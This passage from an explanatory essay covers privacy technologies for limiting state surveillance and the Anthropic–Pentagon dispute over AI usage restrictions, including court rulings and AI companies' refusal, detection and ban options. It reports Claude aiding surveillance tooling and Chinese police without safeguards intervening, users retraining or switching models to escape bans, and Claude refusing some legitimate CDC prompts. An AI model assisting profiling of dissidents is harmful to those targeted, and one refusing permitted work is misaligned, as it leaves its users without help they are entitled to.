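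In a June lecture, *The Ongoing Crypto Wars*, Preneel (2026) quotes an FBI director who argued in 2018 that if engineers can develop driverless cars, they should also be able to design devices that keep data secure and permit access with a court order. But according to Monteiro, researchers with a range of views on government access agree that no such proposal is yet ready for the billions of people with smartphones. A built-in way to decrypt messages could also attract hackers and foreign spies.

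Split keys improve privacy when they restrict an agency that can already read a database freely. But if only the sender and recipient can read a message, a split key held by institutions gives the state a power it did not have. Segal and colleagues limit their proposal to records held by businesses and do not support built-in access to personal devices.

### Publishing numbers instead of names

A government may have a good reason to ask how many people oppose a reservoir without needing to know who they are. *Differential privacy* is a way of answering such questions by adding random noise to the result. It guarantees that any published answer would have been almost as likely if one person's record had been missing:

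P(answer with Marta's record) ≤ e^ε × P(answer without it)

The same holds with the two sides swapped. The operator chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, Marta's record can raise the probability of any answer by at most about 11 percent. For a simple count, this requires adding noise that averages about 10 in either direction, so 140 opponents might appear as 133 or 151, which is accurate enough for planning. If the official asks how many opponents are called Marta Lind, the noise hides whether the true answer is 0 or 1.

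Each question weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. After 100 questions at 0.1 each, the total is 10, and the 11 percent limit becomes a factor of about 22,000. The operator therefore has to stop answering at some point.

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to publish results from the 2020 census, and Apple and Google use it to study how people use their products. But whoever adds the noise may hold the original records and could produce a list of names from them. The published numbers can also expose groups to retaliation. If the governor learns that about 80 percent of the staff at a large school oppose the reservoir, he can cut the school's budget without knowing any names.

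### Proving what happened in secret

An agency that can alter its own audit log can hide a search afterwards. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by including in each entry a "hash" of the entry before it. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, and it changes completely if a single letter does. If the agency deletes entry 40, the hash in entry 41 no longer matches the entry before it, and an outsider who has kept the latest hash can prove that somebody changed the log. The outsider does not need to see the entries until there is a dispute.

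Web browsers already rely on Certificate Transparency, a system that publicly logs the certificates websites use to prove their identity. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) finds that a dishonest operator can still show different versions of the log to different people. Readers therefore have to compare their copies.

Court orders are harder to make public, because a suspect who learns of one may destroy evidence. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a system that lets the public check secret orders without reading them. The paper mentions a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 and accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

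In their system, a judge who signs an order posts a "commitment" to a public log. The commitment is a hash of the order mixed with random text, which reveals nothing now but can later be used to prove what the order said. The agency posts a commitment to its own request, along with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. The agency can prove, for example, that the email address it sent to a company is the one the judge approved. The company checks the log before handing over any data, and a forged order would have no matching commitment from a judge.

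Making a proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking one took at most about a third of a second. The researchers also tested a way for judges to publish totals without revealing their individual figures, by splitting each figure among 12 appeals courts. Adding up figures for 1,000 simulated judges took less than 20 seconds. More complex calculations, such as counting the judges who had issued more than ten orders for Google's data, could take tens of minutes even with far fewer judges.

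The amount of computing required is therefore not a major obstacle. According to MIT CSAIL (2018), Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge whose ideas inspired the system, called it a "proof of concept" and hoped courts would adopt it. No court is publicly known to have done so.

The system would do little against a search for opinions in records an agency already has. Such a search may need neither a judge's order nor a company's help, so there would be nothing to match. A proof can show that two email addresses are identical, but it cannot show whether a question to an AI is really about sabotage or about people's views. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot make people log what they actually do.

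Monteiro describes a 2021 design that deals with part of this problem. It keeps a message locked until information about the warrant appears in a public log, so police cannot bypass the log. An agency's own database could work similarly if an outside institution held one of the keys and released it only for logged searches. That institution would still have to judge whether the stated reason for each search was honest.

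### Can the state order the protections removed?

The main objection to all these measures is that a government powerful enough to order a search can also order companies and officials to remove whatever prevents it. Britain provides a recent example. Apple's Advanced Data Protection stores the keys to a customer's iCloud files on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read the files. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British government secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read them, and that Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025.

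Defenders of technical measures reply that removing them takes time, money and decisions that other people can see. The Apple case partly supports them. The press soon reported the order, and campaigners challenged it in March 2025, according to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*. The government refused to confirm the order for almost two years. On November 19, 2026, a tribunal ruled that the government could not keep the order secret. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the judges' remark that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it.

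But publicity has not restored the feature in Britain. The tribunal has not yet considered whether the order is lawful, and a hearing is expected in the first half of 2027, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The public found out partly because Apple withdrew a feature that customers could see. Another company might have quietly built a way in. Monteiro recalls that experts suspected the US National Security Agency of planting a weakness in Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator used in encryption. This suggests that a state can sometimes weaken protections without anyone noticing for years.

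The Clipper chip is better evidence for the defenders. The government had to persuade people to buy it, which gave opponents time to organise. More than 50,000 people signed a petition, technology companies feared losing foreign customers, and the plan failed.

How much an order can undo also depends on the measure. If nobody recorded Marta's location last year, no order can recover it. The governor could make phone companies start recording now, but he would need their engineers, and the new records wouldn't cover anything before the system started. Differential privacy, split keys and separate databases protect records that still exist, so officials who control all the parts could reassemble them much faster. The system that Segal and colleagues designed using private set intersection has the same weakness, because the phone companies keep their own call records in readable form and a government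 could demand them.

Privacy-preserving searches may make it harder to reduce data collection later. Feigenbaum and Ford concede that if agencies can search phone metadata without exposing bystanders, governments will have a stronger case for blocking a future network that creates little metadata. They still favour such searches because they expect governments to keep demanding the data anyway.

The delay from technical measures is most useful where someone can stop the search in the meantime. If the governor needs a year to rebuild a collection, a court might stop him or voters might remove him before it is ready. If he controls the courts and faces no real election, the measures would only delay him by a year.

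## Can AI companies prevent it by refusing?

Few governments build their own language models. If the governor's office rents one, the company that made it can refuse to help, possibly before the search has run. It can do this in four ways. It can set a *usage policy* that every ordinary customer accepts, with rules such as a ban on profiling dissidents. It can agree on special limits in a *contract* with one large customer, often a government. It can *train the model* to decline certain requests, whoever makes them. It can also *detect and ban* customers who break the rules.

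A usage policy or contract is only a promise by the customer, so the company needs a way to check whether the customer has kept it. A model trained to refuse can do so without anyone monitoring its use, but it has to recognise what the official is doing from the text it is given. The company can also look for misuse across weeks of activity, if it can see that activity.

### What the usage policies forbid

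Anthropic describes its policy as forbidding surveillance, including profiling, scoring and compiling dossiers on activists, journalists and political dissidents. OpenAI's revised policy of October 2025 forbids customers to monitor or profile people's private information without authorisation. It also forbids classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, which includes inferring sensitive attributes. Google's December 2024 policy bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but Google may make exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Meta's licence for its recent Llama models, which anybody can download, forbids users to infer sensitive information about people unless they have a legal right to do so.

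OpenAI's wording fits the governor's list best, because identifying opponents of the reservoir means inferring a sensitive attribute. Anthropic's examples fit Marta Lind less closely, since she is a chemistry teacher who has never campaigned in public. But the company also cites a ban on profiling people without their consent. Meta's rule depends on local law, so a province could satisfy it by passing a law that authorised the list.

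These are rules for the general public. A government that buys AI on a large scale can negotiate its own.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its public one and permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

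Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the prohibition and could not directly see what the military did with Claude. The military version included a tool that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the tool could not block anything.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered staff to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

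Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for companies whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

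Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3, under two laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

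### Does the law already forbid enough?

The Pentagon argued that it did not need the restriction on surveillance. Its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials also objected to any supplier setting limits on military operations. They argued that if a commander and a company disagree about whether a use is permitted, the president and the officials who answer to him should decide.

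Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, made the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he argues that it cannot make itself part of military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations". He adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter essential technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

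Anthropic replied that the law permits too much, arguing in an email to the Pentagon that AI had changed what surveillance could do in ways existing law "was not written to address". Amodei's main example was the bulk purchase of records from data brokers. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Anthropic also made the practical objection that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

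Both sides said they opposed mass surveillance of Americans, but they defined it differently. According to Just Security, the Pentagon does not count its warrantless purchases of data as mass domestic surveillance. An official could therefore sincerely promise never to conduct such surveillance and still ask a model which people in a purchased database hold "unAmerican" views.

This makes the Pentagon's first argument weaker than its second. If the law really banned everything Anthropic wanted to exclude, the restriction would have caused the military no difficulty beyond some arguments about wording. The objection to a supplier's control is more serious because a contract that bans "mass surveillance" without defining it can lead to such arguments, perhaps in the middle of an operation. A precise definition could have reduced that problem, but Amodei and a Pentagon official exchanged draft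 language for three months without reaching agreement.

### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because disputes under the two laws behind the designations go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair procedure and misused the procurement law at issue.

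Lin's ruling drew on the government's own conduct. The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum written after two of them. The memorandum relied on the idea that Anthropic had secret access to Claude inside military systems, but the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger. After the designation, the Pentagon kept negotiating and told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close".

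Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, so companies gained no right to dictate terms. She ruled that the much broader punishment of Anthropic was illegal. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), from a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, points out that she left open whether a company's choice of permitted uses is itself protected speech.

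In the Washington case, however, the federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026) reproduces part of the order, in which the judges describe Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses as the "impetus" for the designation. The judges were reluctant to interfere in the military's choice of AI during an active conflict, and they weighed that concern against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

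On September 25 the same court voted two to one to uphold the designation under a 2018 law on government supply-chain security, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

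Even if a company has no access to a deployed model and so can't shut it down, the model can still fail if its training leads it to refuse an order. Something similar happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. The court record contains no indication that Anthropic caused the refusals deliberately.

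The rulings partly protect the company. Lin struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

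For a company considering a similar refusal, the cost of the dispute may matter more than whether it eventually wins. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. A smaller company might fail before a court reached a judgment.

### The companies that signed

The Pentagon was still able to get AI. In May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Most of these companies accepted the view that existing law set sufficient limits.

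One supplier's refusal stops a government only if the others also refuse or cannot do the job. Google, for example, worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone images, until its contract ended in 2019, after employees protested. The programme continued without Google.

OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance. It announced the first version at the end of February, as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and amended it within days after heavy criticism. The amended wording states that, consistent with applicable law, the Pentagon shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It explicitly rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially bought personal data.

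On paper, the last part goes further than the law, because it covers the purchases that the Pentagon does not regard as surveillance. If a federal agency wanted to flood Marta's valley and the Pentagon used OpenAI's system to search a broker's data for opponents, the search would appear to break the agreement.

Critics doubt that the wording would prevent such surveillance. An analyst could search for foreign saboteurs, receive a list of American opponents as a by-product, and claim that the surveillance of Americans was unintentional. The phrase "consistent with applicable law" could also let the government argue that the clause forbids only what the law already forbids. Like Anthropic's restriction, the clause protects only Americans.

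The two companies may differ more in enforcement than in wording. OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, which should let it keep its safeguards running, whereas Anthropic could neither observe nor block what the military did with Claude. But outsiders cannot check how much of the classified work OpenAI sees. A company that found a violation would also have to decide whether to confront a customer that had recently blacklisted one of its competitors.

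### When the model has to say no

A model can refuse without anyone needing access to classified systems, but it has to recognise a search for disfavoured views. Such a search consists mostly of ordinary tasks. Thousands of businesses ask models to summarise comments and sort them into "for" and "against". A water company might do this to learn why people dislike its reservoir. The governor's office could send the same comments with the same instructions and attach the names afterwards. A model strict enough to refuse both requests would be useless for much legitimate work, including academic studies that measure how well AI infers political views.

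Evidence on how often models refuse is limited. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) gave the public version of ChatGPT 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance and related activities, ranging from camera networks to inferring people's political beliefs. It gave substantive help with 33 of them, or 60 percent.

This shows that a widely used chatbot would help with many such requests, but the 60 percent is not a general rate of compliance. The researchers wrote and adjusted the requests themselves instead of drawing a representative sample, and ran each one only once without extra prompting. One person judged all the answers, although two AI models that scored them separately mostly agreed. The study covered a single product between March and May 2026, and OpenAI did not disclose which version was answering. Not every helpful answer was a failure,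 because some of the requests also had lawful uses, such as a large camera network that could serve an airport as well as a police state.

The study also did not measure how much difference the help would make. Hussain and Vincent accept that much of the information was probably available elsewhere in scattered form, and that a skilled surveillance engineer could manage without the help. They think it matters more to people with little expertise and to states with limited technical capacity.

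Anthropic's account of real misuse suggests that models are better at refusing requests that openly state a harmful purpose than technical tasks that serve one. In the Iranian case, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with much of the surveillance software. The operator recruiting informants in Syria could not get help with covert interrogation or creating fake identities in bulk, but did get help with profiles and recruitment messages. In one of the Chinese police cases, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic says it is using these failures to improve its training and detection.

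Refusal training could still stop some searches. An official who types "list the disloyal teachers" has stated the purpose, and may give up or reconsider when the model declines. The training probably works best against casual misuse, and worst against an agency whose programmers have divided the work into small steps.

### Bans, and the models that replace a banned one

Banning users has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because an investigator can look at many requests together. A single request to sort 25 posts looks innocent, but thousands of them about one country's opposition look like surveillance. Anthropic caught the surveillance vendor S2T this way while S2T's platform was still at the pilot stage.

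Detecting misuse raises the base rate problem again. If 1,000 of a company's 100 million accounts belonged to people hunting for dissidents, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the rest would flag about 100,000 innocent customers. The company therefore could not safely ban flagged accounts automatically.

To find people who misuse AI for surveillance, a company has to analyse its customers' conversations, many of which are as private as anything on Marta's phone. This gives the company a system for searching those conversations by the customer's purpose, and a government might demand access to it.

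A banned user can switch to another AI model. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Axios that the company has seen users move to open-source models when its safeguards or bans created too much friction. In Mali, the finished surveillance platform could run without Claude.

Open-weight models weaken all four forms of refusal. The developer cannot see who runs a downloaded model or switch it off, so a ban has no effect and a licence is hard to enforce. The user can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. A government does not need the most advanced model for this work, as open-weight models did about as well as the best commercial ones in the tests by Wen and Li and by Hilbig.

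Bans still have some value. They can interrupt a project before it is finished and delay the operator. The consultant in Mali, for example, might have taken much longer without Claude. A ban can also help expose a secret programme. Anthropic published its findings and shared technical details with other companies and authorities, and without this the public might know nothing about Lakana 360. But a company can expose only the users it can see, so such reports will reveal less as more agencies move to their own machines.

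### Should companies hold this power?

A company can decline to take part in a search without forbidding the government to carry it out, just as an engineer can turn down a job. The engineer may also know better than the client what the equipment can do, and Anthropic said its restrictions reflected how its models behave. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic's case in a court brief, even though their employers were competing for the same contracts.

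The objection that nobody elected these companies gets stronger as their number shrinks. If only three firms made useful models and all of them refused, executives whom voters cannot remove would in effect be deciding what an elected government may do. They might refuse a search for lawful critics, which would protect Marta, but they could also refuse to help investigate a violent movement they sympathised with.

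The strength of this objection depends on what the company refuses to do. If a model stops working in combat, people may die within minutes, so the military has good reason to want control. Refusing to help an agency list the people who dislike a reservoir puts nobody in that kind of danger. The government can also get around a company's veto by switching suppliers, as the Pentagon did.

Company refusals are also an unreliable safeguard because companies can change their policies. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use during the negotiations, and the surveillance limit it kept covered only Americans. Another company might give up the remaining restrictions for a large enough contract, and the public might never see the new terms.

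EFF supported Anthropic's right to refuse but did not want people's privacy to depend on closed-door negotiations or "the whims of private companies". It wants Congress to write the limits into law. Congress has considered a narrower measure. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill would prevent the government from declaring a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. The bill would make it safer for a company to refuse, but the Pentagon could still turn to another company that agreed to its terms.
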